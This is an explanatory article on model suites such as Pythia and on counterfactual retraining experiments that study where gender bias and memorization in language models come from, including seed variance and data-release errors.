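# Controlled model suites and the cost of counterfactual training experiments

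## Why train a whole family of models to explain one property?

A language model is a neural network that estimates how probable each possible next word is in a text. Developers train it by adjusting the network on a very large body of text to improve these estimates. The trained model shows many regularities that nobody chose to put there. To find out where one came from, researchers can run a counterfactual training experiment, in which they train the model again with one thing changed and compare the result with the original. A model suite is a family of models that share one training recipe and differ only in listed ways, such as size or data. Research suites include the training data and copies of the models saved during training, so outsiders can make these comparisons too.

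The sentence "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" doesn't make clear who was late, and language models tend to resolve such ambiguity by stereotype. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) tested four public models and found that, on average, they were 6.8 times more likely to pick a stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was female, and 3.4 times more likely to pick a stereotypically male one when it was male. One plausible explanation is that a model leans towards "he" for doctors because that pairing occurs so often in its training text. Alternatively, the cause may be one of the many other differences between texts about doctors and texts about nurses, the network may exaggerate a small imbalance, or a later stage of training may have introduced the bias.

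### The vocabulary of training

Everything a model has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are tens of millions to many billions of numbers that turn an input into a prediction. A program called a tokenizer splits the input text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each training step, the network makes predictions for a batch of tokens, and the training program computes the loss, a measure of how wrong they were. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of one in four gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. An algorithm called the optimizer then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. This cycle repeats for many thousands of steps, sometimes millions. BERT, a 2018 Google model used in much of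 the older research, learns in the same way, except that it fills in hidden words within a passage instead of predicting the next one.

Developers choose some settings, called hyperparameters, before training. These include the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, and the batch size, which is the amount of text used per step. The parameters' starting values and the order of the training data are random, but a number called the seed fixes both, so anyone who reuses the seed gets the same values and order. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one point in training. If the developers also save the optimizer's internal state, they can resume training from that point.

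### What inspection and counting leave open

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes mediation analysis, a technique for studying a finished model. It starts from a prompt such as "The nurse said that" and compares the probabilities of "she" and "he" as the next word. The analyst then replaces "nurse" with "man" and traces which components of the network carry the resulting change. This locates the components behind the biased prediction, but it can't show which feature of the training text produced them, because the weights don't record which documents shaped them.

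Where the training text is public, researchers can also count how often a pattern appears in it and compare that with the model's output. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Far Can Bias Go?* for Dolma, the open corpus used to train the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 7B. They sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and found that only 28 occupations appeared more often with female terms than with male ones. When they prompted OLMo 7B to write about the same occupations, the shares of women in its output followed those in the corpus but were generally somewhat lower.

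We would expect this pattern if pronoun counts cause the leaning, but also if the counts are one symptom of something broader. In a corpus where surgeons are mostly "he", they will probably also have men's names and be described in terms used for men elsewhere in the corpus. A correlation across occupations cannot separate these explanations. Thaler and colleagues also tested two further versions of OLMo 7B, which had extra training on instructions and on human preferences after pretraining, the long first stage on general text. One portrayed women in more balanced proportions and the other over-represented women in most occupations, although the prompts also had to be worded differently for these versions. The pronouns that a chat model produces may therefore be a poor guide to its pretraining text.

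### Why unrelated public models make poor comparisons

Comparing two public models, one with a strong leaning and one with a weak one, would not show whether their training texts caused the difference. Even if the texts differed in the suspected way, the models would almost certainly also differ in architecture (the design of the network), tokenizer, parameter count, number of training tokens, hyperparameters and later tuning, any of which could account for the difference in leaning. Adding a third or fourth public model helps less than one might hope, because models from different developers differ in many of these choices at once, and there are more choices than models.

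Training the same architecture on different corpora is better, but the corpora still differ in more than the suspected cause. The BERT experiments in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) used English web text and Wikipedia. "Professor" was more closely tied to masculine pronouns in Wikipedia than in the web text, and "model" more closely tied to feminine ones, but the two corpora also differed in topic, style and vocabulary. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023), which introduced the suite of that name, gives this problem as the reason for altering one corpus instead of comparing two.

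Even models from the same family can be too different to compare fairly. Before Pythia, a study of how model size affects the memorization of training text had to rely on the GPT-Neo family. Biderman and colleagues point out that those models were trained on slightly different data, in different orders, with checkpoints saved at inconsistent intervals.

### The counterfactual training experiment

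What remains is to make the second model oneself. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, define a controlled pretraining experiment as training from scratch to isolate the effect of a targeted intervention, which may be a change to the data, the architecture or the training objective. When researchers carry out two complete runs that differ only in the intervention, the result is a from-scratch pair. A cheaper form, replay, goes back to a saved checkpoint and resumes training on the original data, with or without the intervention. "Counterfactual training experiment" covers both, and both yield the same simple contrast:

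effect = (average of the measured property over runs with the intervention) − (average over runs without it)

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) applied this test to almost exactly the question about doctors. They started from early checkpoints of the OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and edited the next stretch of training text. In every document that mentioned a profession for which the model showed a bias, they changed the stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender, whether or not the pronouns referred to that profession. They then retrained the models on that stretch, three times for each condition. On a test where the model has to work out who a pronoun refers to, they measured the gap in accuracy between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that go against it. The gap shrank at both sizes, for both male- and female-stereotyped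 professions, and it shrank more in the smaller model, which had the larger bias to begin with.

The pairing is therefore a cause, but how much it contributes remains open. Nadkarni and colleagues define a causal effect as a measurable change after a controlled modification, which allows for other causes. A companion experiment on factual knowledge shows how much other causes may contribute. For facts such as the capital of France, they replaced every document in the latest stretch of training that contained both halves of the fact. Accuracy fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the score from always guessing the most common answer. The pronoun experiment also covered only 500 training steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger, early in training. It establishes that the pairing affects the model at that stage, but not whether the effect would last through the rest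 of a full run.

### What has to stay the same

Researchers can credit the difference to the intervention only if the two sets of runs match in everything else. Both sets need the same architecture, parameter count, tokenizer, hyperparameters (including the learning rate schedule), number of training tokens, and order of the documents that the intervention leaves unchanged. A pair of runs trained from scratch must share a seed, and a pair replayed from a checkpoint must share that checkpoint and its optimizer state. Researchers must also use the same test for both sets, with identically worded prompts.

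Some unwanted differences come from the intervention itself. Deleting documents, for instance, also changes the mix of topics and how often unrelated words occur. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) balanced a small corpus by adding a gender-flipped copy of each sentence that contained a gendered term. The corpus grew by about 59 percent, so any change in the model might have come from repetition. They therefore trained another model on a corpus with an equal number of randomly chosen sentences duplicated. Its language performance dropped as much as the balanced model's, but its bias fell only a little, so the balancing probably caused most of the balanced model's reduction in bias.

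Random variation between runs is harder to remove. Nadkarni and colleagues found that even exact repeats of a run, with the same starting state and the same ordered data, gave different results, which they attribute to the way training spreads its arithmetic over many processors. Changing the seed has a much larger effect. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT 25 times with different seeds and found that the correlation between a model's pronoun errors and the real share of women and men in 60 occupations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. They therefore distinguish an artifact (one particular trained model) from the procedure that produced it. Claims about the effect of training data are about the procedure, so a single model is weak evidence for them.

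The formula uses averages because results vary between seeds. When Sellam and colleagues trained each of the 25 models further on text with randomly swapped pronouns, the average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261. This drop of 0.162 is about a quarter of the spread between seeds, so someone who compared one untreated model with one treated model from a different seed could easily have found no effect, or an increase. Because each treated model started from a known untreated one, the researchers could compare them seed by seed, and the correlation fell in most of the pairs.

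The design is still flawed because the treated models trained for 50,000 more steps than the untreated ones. The −0.162 therefore includes any effect that 50,000 more steps on ordinary text would have had. That effect is probably small compared with two million steps of earlier training, but ruling it out would have required a third set of runs.

### Four comparisons within a suite

A suite can support comparisons across sizes, checkpoints, seeds and interventions. Only the comparison across interventions contrasts models retrained on different data, but its result is hard to interpret without the other three.

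Comparing models of different sizes shows whether a property grows or fades as parameters increase. For gender and occupation, earlier results are mixed. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its Gopher models, reports no consistent relation between size and gender bias. The bias fell slightly in larger models when the test sentence used "was", but the trend vanished when the sentence used "is". Even a clear trend would not have shown that pronoun counts in the training text cause the bias, because it would have described the effect of changing the model's size, not the effect of changing the text.

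Checkpoints from one training run can show when a property changes, but they don't isolate the cause. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) tracked BERT-type models through pretraining and found that their biases rose and fell. The study compared these changes with how often each profession occurs in the training text, but it could not count occurrences directly, so it estimated them from Google's Ngram data on printed books. Even exact counts would not have isolated the cause, because two checkpoints of one run differ by all the text the model processed between them, and usually by the learning rate too.

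Runs that differ only in the random seed show how much a property varies by chance, which helps distinguish a real effect from noise. They can also show that a property isn't needed to do the task well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), the pretraining seed changed how heavily BERT-based models relied on gendered correlations, and that reliance had little to do with their accuracy on the main task.

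Suppose a pronoun intervention lowers a bias score by 0.05. If changing the seed alone can move the score by 0.3, one pair of runs can't show that the intervention caused the drop. If the score swings widely between neighbouring checkpoints, the effect may depend on when training stopped. And if the effect appears only in a model with 100 million parameters, it is weak evidence about larger models. Few projects can afford to compare interventions, seeds, checkpoints and model sizes all at once. Pythia, a public release of 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, was an early attempt to provide several of these comparisons together.

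### The problem of size

The standards above are easiest to meet in small models. Sellam and colleagues could train 25 complete models on ordinary text and another 25 on pronoun-swapped text because their version of BERT had only about 110 million parameters. Trhlik and colleagues used less data and cut processor time per experiment by more than 90% compared with a standard BERT run, so they could run several seeds and extra controls. They say that debiasing methods that look promising at this scale still need validation on larger models.

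The models that people use, and whose behaviour most needs explaining, are large, and developers typically train the largest only once. Bordt and Pawelczyk identify the cost of training as the severe limit on controlled training experiments. They propose reducing it by running ten experiments in a single training run, which they did with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. A result from a small model applies to a large one only if the effect also occurs at the larger size. Testing that directly means retraining the large model with the same change, which is the experiment the small model was meant to replace.

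## What does Pythia hold constant, and what did its altered-data versions show?

EleutherAI, an open research group, released Pythia in 2023 to study how language models develop during training and change with size. Biderman and colleagues checked the public model families of the time against three requirements and found none that met them all. Anyone had to be able to download the models and their training data, there had to be a record of exactly which text a model had processed before each checkpoint, and the design had to stay the same from the smallest model to the largest. Meta's OPT family fell short partly because its training data was private. BLOOM, a multilingual family, came closer, but when training became unstable, its developers went back to an earlier point and skipped the text that caused the problem, so the BLOOM models differ slightly in what they processed, and there is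 no record of where.

### One recipe at eight sizes

Pythia has 16 models, two at each of eight sizes. EleutherAI trained one of each pair on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. Every model trained for 143,000 steps, each using 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. That is 2,097,152 tokens per step and about 300 billion in total. The Pile comes to 334 billion tokens with Pythia's tokenizer, so the models trained on the standard version made a single pass through about 90% of it.

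Within each of the two sets, all eight sizes processed the same sequences in the same order. Because the batch size is also the same, every model in a set, from 70M to 12B parameters, has processed identical text by any given step. Developers usually train small models with smaller batches because they believe large batches make training unstable. Biderman and colleagues used batches four to eight times the usual size for models under a billion parameters and saw no instability. To keep the models consistent, they also used some design features common in very large models, even though they expected these to hurt the small models' performance. To their surprise, the small models performed as well as OPT models of the same size.

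Each model has 154 checkpoints. They include the random starting weights, the weights after steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the weights after every thousandth step. EleutherAI also published the tokenized data, a script that rebuilds the sequence of batches, and a viewer that lists the contents of any batch. Someone who notices a change between steps 20,000 and 21,000 can therefore look up all 1,024,000 sequences that the model processed in between. The project's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms mirrors, advises researchers to download the prepared files rather than tokenize the Pile again, because a fresh copy might not preserve the order.

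### What still changes with size

Biderman and colleagues list the settings that differ between model sizes. In the table below, token tables are the parts of the network that turn tokens into numbers and back. Width is how many numbers represent each token inside the network, and attention heads are the units in each layer that draw information from earlier tokens.

| Model | Parameters outside the token tables | Layers | Width | Attention heads | Peak learning rate |
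|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 18.9 million | 6 | 512 | 8 | 0.00100 |
| 160M | 85.1 million | 12 | 768 | 12 | 0.00060 |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 0.00030 |
| 1.0B | 806 million | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 0.00030 |
| 1.4B | 1.21 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 0.00020 |
| 2.8B | 2.52 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 0.00016 |
| 6.9B | 6.44 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 0.00012 |
| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 0.00012 |

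The parameter counts in the models' names include the token tables, which inflates the small models most. The tables contain almost three quarters of the 70M model's parameters, against a few percent of the 12B model's. By those counts, the largest model is about 170 times the size of the smallest, but without the tables the ratio is about 600. Biderman and colleagues recommend the count without the tables for most analyses.

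The models in the table differ in more than parameter count. From the smallest to the largest, the peak learning rate falls by a factor of eight, and depth and width don't grow together. The 1.0B model is twice as wide as the 410M model but has 16 layers instead of 24. If some property jumps between these two, the cause could be parameter count, width or depth. The 1.4B model helps separate these because it has the depth of the 410M model and the width of the 1.0B model, although its learning rate differs from both.

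Other differences were accidental. EleutherAI trained the 1.0B model in a different number format from the rest because, according to the project documentation, its loss spiked late in training in the original format and did not recover. The training program set the starting weights of the 6.9B and 12B models by a different method because their configuration files left out one value. An unsigned 2026 note on the suite, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, cites a discussion of this in the project's repository.

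Because all Pythia models train on the same amount of text, the smaller ones process more text per parameter. At 300 billion tokens, the 70M model has processed about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the 12B model about 25. Comparing the final checkpoints therefore means comparing a small model trained for a very long time relative to its size with a large model trained for a much shorter time relative to its size. A suite with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters would avoid this, but its models would not all have processed the same text.

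### The first version and its replacement

The Pythia models now in use are EleutherAI's second version. In the first, now called v0, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches of 4 million tokens, while the others used 2 million. The learning rate of most models fell to 10% of its peak by the end of training, but in the 6.9B and 12B models it fell to zero. EleutherAI made these settings uniform, retrained the whole suite, added the early checkpoints, and replaced the public files on 31 March 2023. Retraining doubled the total computing time to 544,280 hours on Nvidia A100 processors. Biderman and colleagues repeated all their analyses on the new models, and according to EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* model card, benchmark performance did not differ between the versions.

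The correction matters even though the benchmark scores were equal, because Biderman and colleagues altered the pronouns in the last 7% of training and compared the effect across model sizes. With a final learning rate of zero, the 6.9B model would have started that stretch at about 1% of its peak rate, while the smaller models would have started it at about 11%. Replaying that stretch would then have had much less effect on the 6.9B model than on the others.

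The old models are still available, but their labels can be misleading. Some v0 models were trained with batches twice as large, so EleutherAI doubled their step numbers to match the amount of text. For example, the file marked step 1,000 for the v0 version of the 1.4B model holds the weights after step 500. In January 2023, EleutherAI also renamed every model to include the embedding and unembedding parameters in its size. The 70M model was previously called 19M.

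### The deduplicated twins

The second set of models tests the effect of removing near-duplicate documents from the training data. To find them, EleutherAI used MinHash, which reduces each document to a short numerical signature so that a program can estimate how much two documents overlap without comparing them word by word. Documents with an estimated overlap above 87% counted as near-duplicates. Removing the extra copies cut the Pile from 334 billion tokens to 207 billion. Every model trains for 300 billion tokens, so the models in this set went through their data about one and a half times.

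Earlier research had found that training on deduplicated data produces better models that memorize less, but Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit for performance. One of their tests was LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. Their results, given as percentages correct, include a checkpoint at step 93,000, the last one they measured before the deduplicated models began a second pass through their data.

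| Model | Standard, step 93,000 | Deduplicated, step 93,000 | Standard, final | Deduplicated, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 21.4 | 23.0 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| 160M | 36.8 | 39.8 | 32.8 | 34.2 |
| 410M | 50.0 | 52.9 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| 1.0B | 54.9 | 57.3 | 56.2 | 58.0 |
| 1.4B | 59.2 | 59.8 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| 2.8B | 63.3 | 63.3 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 6.9B | 65.7 | 67.0 | 67.3 | 68.9 |
| 12B | 68.4 | 69.7 | 70.5 | 71.0 |

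The final scores can't isolate the effect of duplicates, because by then the deduplicated models have also repeated 93 billion tokens. If removing duplicates helped and repeating the data hurt, the two effects could cancel out. The scores at step 93,000 avoid this problem. There the deduplicated models lead at seven of the eight sizes, and their average lead across all eight is 1.6 points, which falls to 0.9 by the end of training. Removing duplicates could have helped slightly, with the second pass undoing part of the benefit. The pattern could also be chance, because each score has a sampling error of about 0.6 points and each model was trained only once. The other benchmarks give little evidence of a general benefit. On WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, the final deduplicated models score lower than the standard ones at the six smallest sizes and higher at the two largest.

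The table also shows why it helps to have a standard version of each deduplicated model. Between step 93,000 and the end, the deduplicated 70M and 160M models get worse by 3.8 and 5.6 points, but the standard models, which never repeat their data, also get worse, by 2.9 and 4.0 points. Most of the decline must therefore have a cause other than the second pass, which anyone who looked only at the deduplicated models would probably have blamed.

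Even before the second pass, the twins aren't a from-scratch pair in the strict sense. The two datasets were shuffled separately, so the documents they share come at different points in training. Deduplication also changes the mix of sources, because the makers of the Pile had deliberately repeated some parts of it. Ecosyste.ms' *EleutherAI/pythia issues and pull requests* also lists an open complaint that the deduplicated files lack the markers that separate documents, which, if correct, is another difference between the twins.

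EleutherAI may have trained the deduplicated 2.8B model on the standard Pile by mistake. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an independent replication, tested this by starting from the published initial weights, training briefly on each dataset, and measuring how far the results were from the published checkpoint. In every setting that tried both datasets, training on the standard Pile ended up closer, with a distance of 2.36 against 2.63 in the best reproduction. In the same test on the 70M model, training on the deduplicated Pile ended up closer, as expected if EleutherAI used the right data there. The replicator calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive". The two 2.8B models also have identical scores on LAMBADA and on an easy science test at step 93,000, which fits the suspicion but is weak evidence for it.

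The replication also found corrupted files for the standard 2.8B model. In one file format, every checkpoint was a copy of the deduplicated model's checkpoint at the same step, so anyone using those files to compare the two models would have compared the deduplicated model with itself. EleutherAI has since begun to repair the files.

### Rewriting the pronouns

The pronoun experiment gives a cleaner comparison because each altered model shares almost its entire training history with an unaltered one. Biderman and colleagues took the deduplicated 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models back to the checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training, when 7% of the run remained. They restored the weights and the optimizer's internal state, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and finished training. They changed nothing else, including the order of the text. They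 also ran a longer version for the 1.4B model, starting 63 billion tokens before the end, with 21% of the run remaining.

The Pythia researchers tested the altered-data models on two benchmarks, which they had to adapt because neither was designed for models that predict the next word. WinoBias consists of sentences with two occupations and a pronoun. In the adapted version, the prompt contains a sentence about, say, a mover and a librarian, and a question about whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". The score is the share of questions for which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped pronoun, so 1 means that it always follows the stereotype and 0.5 means that it has no overall leaning. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence is more predictable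 to the model, so 50% means no overall leaning.

On WinoBias, the score fell in all five altered models, and it fell further in the larger ones. The 6.9B model went from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring the opposite ones. On CrowS-Pairs, bias also fell at all four sizes, most clearly in the larger models. LAMBADA scores hardly changed, and Biderman and colleagues conclude that the swap reduced bias without much harm to general language ability. But LAMBADA isn't designed to test pronouns, so it probably wouldn't show whether the models had become worse at predicting "he" in a passage about a man.

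EleutherAI released the altered models and, on its page for the 1.4B version, warns against using it for anything except research on gendered pronouns. The weights of the longer version, *pythia-intervention-long-1.4b-deduped* (2023), date from 9 March 2023, three weeks before the corrected suite replaced v0. Anyone comparing an altered model with an unaltered one should therefore check that both come from the same version of the suite.

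### How far the pronoun result goes

The direction of the effect is fairly certain. If the swap did nothing and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, the WinoBias score would fall at all four model sizes about one time in 16. The matching result on a second benchmark makes chance an even less likely explanation, although the two tests measure related things in the same models.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Biderman and colleagues ran each condition once and compared the altered models with the original runs. They don't describe a control that resumed training on unaltered data, which would have shown how much stopping and restarting alone changes the scores. Their CrowS-Pairs scores also fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints, and they leave open whether the bias itself fluctuates or the benchmark is unreliable. The benchmarks give conflicting results even for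 the unaltered models. Biderman and colleagues suggest, from the WinoBias results, that larger models have less stereotypical bias, but on CrowS-Pairs the larger models are more biased. Nadkarni and colleagues, who edited pronouns early in the training of OLMo 2, found a larger effect in their smaller model, the reverse of the pattern in Pythia.

The swap also replaced all the masculine pronouns with feminine ones rather than balancing the two, so the new text was more lopsided than the old. Names and words such as "father" stayed the same, so many men in the altered text were referred to as "she". Both benchmarks combine stereotypes about men and women into a single score, which makes the result hard to interpret. A model that became more likely to choose "her" for every occupation would move away from the stereotype for movers and towards it for librarians. If the test had equal numbers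 of both kinds of question, a strong enough tilt would bring the WinoBias score to 0.5, which counts as no bias, even though the model answered "her" every time. Unless the test has more masculine stereotypes than feminine ones, the reversal in the 6.9B model seems to need further explanation. Separate scores for stereotypically male and stereotypically female occupations would help settle this.

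Timing limits the conclusion as well. Pythia's learning rate follows a cosine curve from its peak down to 10% of the peak. Leaving aside the short warm-up at the start, and writing t for the fraction of training completed:

learning rate ÷ peak = 0.1 + 0.45 × (1 + cos(π × t))

When 7% of training remained (t = 0.93), the learning rate was about 11% of its peak, and when 21% remained (t = 0.79), it was about 19%. Adding up the learning rates of the remaining steps gives a rough idea of how much training could still change the weights. By that measure, the last 7% of steps account for about 1.3% of the whole run, and the last 21% for about 5%. Even so small a share was enough to reverse the leaning of the 6.9B model.

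A swap throughout training might therefore have had a much larger effect. But the models processed the altered text last, with no ordinary text afterward to undo its influence, so the scores may show the effect at its strongest. The models had also already processed the altered passages once with the original pronouns, since by the paper's token counts the deduplicated models begin their second pass at 207 billion tokens, and even the longer intervention starts at about 237 billion. The experiment shows that late training on feminine pronouns can override an association that a model has already learned, but not what the model would have learned if the pronouns had been different from the start, or whether the original imbalance produced the bias.

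Biderman and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration of a method, and it succeeded as one. They could attribute the change to the pronouns because they knew which text came next in training and could alter only the pronouns in it.

### Does it matter when a document appears?

A known data order is also useful without any retraining. EleutherAI shuffled the data at random, so a document's position is unrelated to its content. Early and late documents are therefore comparable groups, and any systematic difference in how well the model has memorized them must come from their position.

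Biderman and colleagues used this to test whether models memorize more of the text they see late in training. If a network keeps reworking what it has learned, it should reproduce late text word for word more often, because it has had less time to turn that text into more general knowledge. They took the first 64 tokens of every training sequence, about 146 million sequences for each model, and prompted the finished model with the first 32. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model produced the next 32 tokens exactly. Both lengths were largely arbitrary, but testing all reasonable combinations would have taken about as much computation as training the suite again.

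They then counted the memorized sequences in each batch of 512 and compared the counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the average is λ per batch, the probability of finding exactly k is

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

If batches averaged two memorized sequences each, for instance, about 14% of them would contain none, whether they came early or late in training. The counts for the 12B models fitted this distribution extremely well, with and without deduplication. Memorized sequences were spread evenly through the run, so Biderman and colleagues concluded that training order has little impact on memorization. Developers therefore can't protect sensitive text by placing it at the beginning or the end. Biderman and colleagues still suggest placing it at the beginning, because developers might then discover before the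 run ends that the model has memorized it.

Later work on the same models found that training order does leave a trace. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, tested whether the probability a model assigns to a training example correlates with the example's position in the training order. The deduplicated 6.9B model assigned slightly higher probabilities to text from later in its own training. The standard 6.9B model, tested on the same text in the same order, showed almost no correlation because it had processed its data in a different order. The trace also survives further training. For all but six of more than 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, the probability of finding such a strong correlation by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million.

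The two results are compatible because probabilities reveal much smaller changes than a test of exact reproduction does. Few sequences can be expected to pass a test that requires all 32 tokens to match, and a slight upward drift in the number that pass would barely affect the fit to a Poisson distribution. With probabilities, even a faint trend becomes clear across many examples. Training order therefore has little effect on whether a passage can be extracted word for word, but a detectable effect on the probability the model assigns to it.

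Repetition in the data may be another reason why position matters so little for exact copying. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that after 10,000 steps, only 7% of training, Pythia could already produce more than 80% of the memorized sequences by a token-level measure, almost double the figure for the comparison groups. If the memorized sequences are spread evenly through the run, the model had not yet reached most of them, so it must have learned them from earlier copies or found them easy to predict. The official position of such a sequence is therefore a poor guide to when the model first processed its text.

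The order also makes it possible to estimate what a model would have been like without a given batch, again without training anything. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, borrowed a method from economics called difference-in-differences. They measured how much the log-probability of a batch rose between the checkpoint just before the model trained on it and some later checkpoint. They then subtracted the rise over the same period for text that the model never trained on:

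memorization = (change for the trained batch) − (change for the untrained text)

If the average log-probability rises by 0.5 for the batch and by 0.3 for the untrained text, training on the batch accounts for about 0.2 of the batch's rise, because the model would have improved by about 0.3 anyway. This assumes that both groups of text would have followed the same trend if the model had trained on neither, which random shuffling makes plausible. The method gives an average for a batch and can't show what a single document contributed.

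Lesci and colleagues found that memorization is stronger and lasts longer in larger models, and that its pattern is similar enough across sizes to predict a large model's behaviour from a small one. They also found that memorization depends strongly on where a text appears in training and on the learning rate at that point. In Pythia, the learning rate follows the same fixed schedule in every run, so a text's position determines the learning rate. Both factors also make it difficult to extrapolate from an intervention in the last 7% of training to a full run.

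### How the suite has aged

Pythia's models are weak by current standards. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026), which announces a newer suite modelled on Pythia, notes that Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time. Researchers can still use Pythia to study memorization, simple associations and the early stages of language learning, but not to find the origin of an ability that none of its models has.

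People have also continued to find errors in Pythia. EleutherAI added models with 14 and 31 million parameters in November 2023. Until February 2026, according to *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, the files published as their standard versions contained models trained on the deduplicated Pile. Studies that used these files as standard models may therefore have confused the effect of the data with the one they meant to measure. Such errors are probably common in model releases, and these were found because outsiders had the data and checkpoints to look for them.

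Exact replay is harder than the published design suggests. For years, EleutherAI offered only the final step's optimizer state for download and supplied the rest by email. Many more of these files are now online, though *Pythia: what the released paths let us see* describes their coverage as inconsistent. The replication of the 2.8B model also used 8 or 16 processors where EleutherAI had used 64, so each processor had to add up several small portions of a batch before every update, which changed the rounding errors. None of its reproductions matched the published weights exactly. An outsider repeating something like the pronoun experiment should therefore replay the unaltered text on the same machines and use that run as the comparison, because even a replay without an intervention would differ slightly from the published final model.

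The largest gap in the design is that every model in the original suite used the same seed, 1234, so the suite can't show how much of any result is due to chance. Biderman and colleagues considered training each model several times but decided against it because they estimated that 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars. EleutherAI has since trained models with nine more seeds, though only at sizes up to 410 million parameters.

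## How much do results change when only the random seed changes?

A from-scratch pair yields one score with the intervention and one without. The gap between them contains the effect, but also the luck of both runs:

measured difference = effect + (luck of the treated run − luck of the untreated run)

Comparing a single pair of runs can't separate the effect of an intervention from variation between seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two runs with unrelated seeds has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, even when the intervention does nothing. Giving both runs the same seed helps to the extent that the seed shifts both scores in the same way, but a single pair doesn't show how much it does. Madaan and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, therefore ask that a gain from a new dataset or hyperparameter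 exceed the variation between seeds in the unchanged setup. Measuring that variation takes repeated runs, which the original Pythia suite lacks.

### Nine new seeds at five sizes

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained the five smallest Pythia models (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M) with nine new seeds each. The 45 new runs, released in March 2025, use the same code, hyperparameters, checkpoint schedule and standard version of the Pile as the originals. They have about 7,000 checkpoints in total. With the original model counted as seed 0, each size has ten runs.

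A new seed changes the starting weights and the contents of the training sequences. The training program shuffles the documents, then packs them end to end into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so a different shuffle puts different documents side by side and cuts them in different places. A researcher who traces a change in seed 0 to a particular batch can't look for the same batch in seed 5, only for the same documents.

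At the two smallest sizes, 14M and 31M, seed 0 may differ from the other seeds in its training data as well. Van der Wal and colleagues use the published models for seed 0, and at these sizes the published files were apparently mislabelled and came from training on deduplicated data.

### Similar scores, different answers

Van der Wal and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks, including science questions and LAMBADA. Models of the same size generally reached similar accuracy whatever their seed. On the four benchmarks where all sizes beat random guessing, only two of the 50 runs were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size.

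The individual answers vary much more. To measure this, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two sets of answers for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means identical answers, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. On two sets of science questions, agreement with seed 0 peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until the end of training. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, they agree on 25% of questions by chance, so a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. So two finished models with the same score can give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

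Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak appeared because the models all began with the same wrong default answers, so it probably doesn't mean that they had learned the same facts. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the models' next-token probabilities, using five of the new seeds at each size, and found a pattern that fits this explanation. Between about steps 16 and 256, the models quickly became more alike as they learned how common each word is, while mostly ignoring context. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they learned to use context and moved apart, although every model's loss kept falling. After that, they slowly became more alike again, faster at the larger sizes. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started.

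The models also converged much more on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of" than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. The models' predictions for rare tokens differed more at the end of training than at the start.

### Which effects show up in a few runs

An effect on an average over many predictions can be large compared with the variation between seeds. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports training 135-million-parameter models with and without a component for copying earlier text, using three seeds for each. In the standard architecture, the component lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) from 16.33 to 15.83. The standard deviation between seeds was only 0.02 to 0.03, so a single pair of models, one with the component and one without, would have shown the effect clearly.

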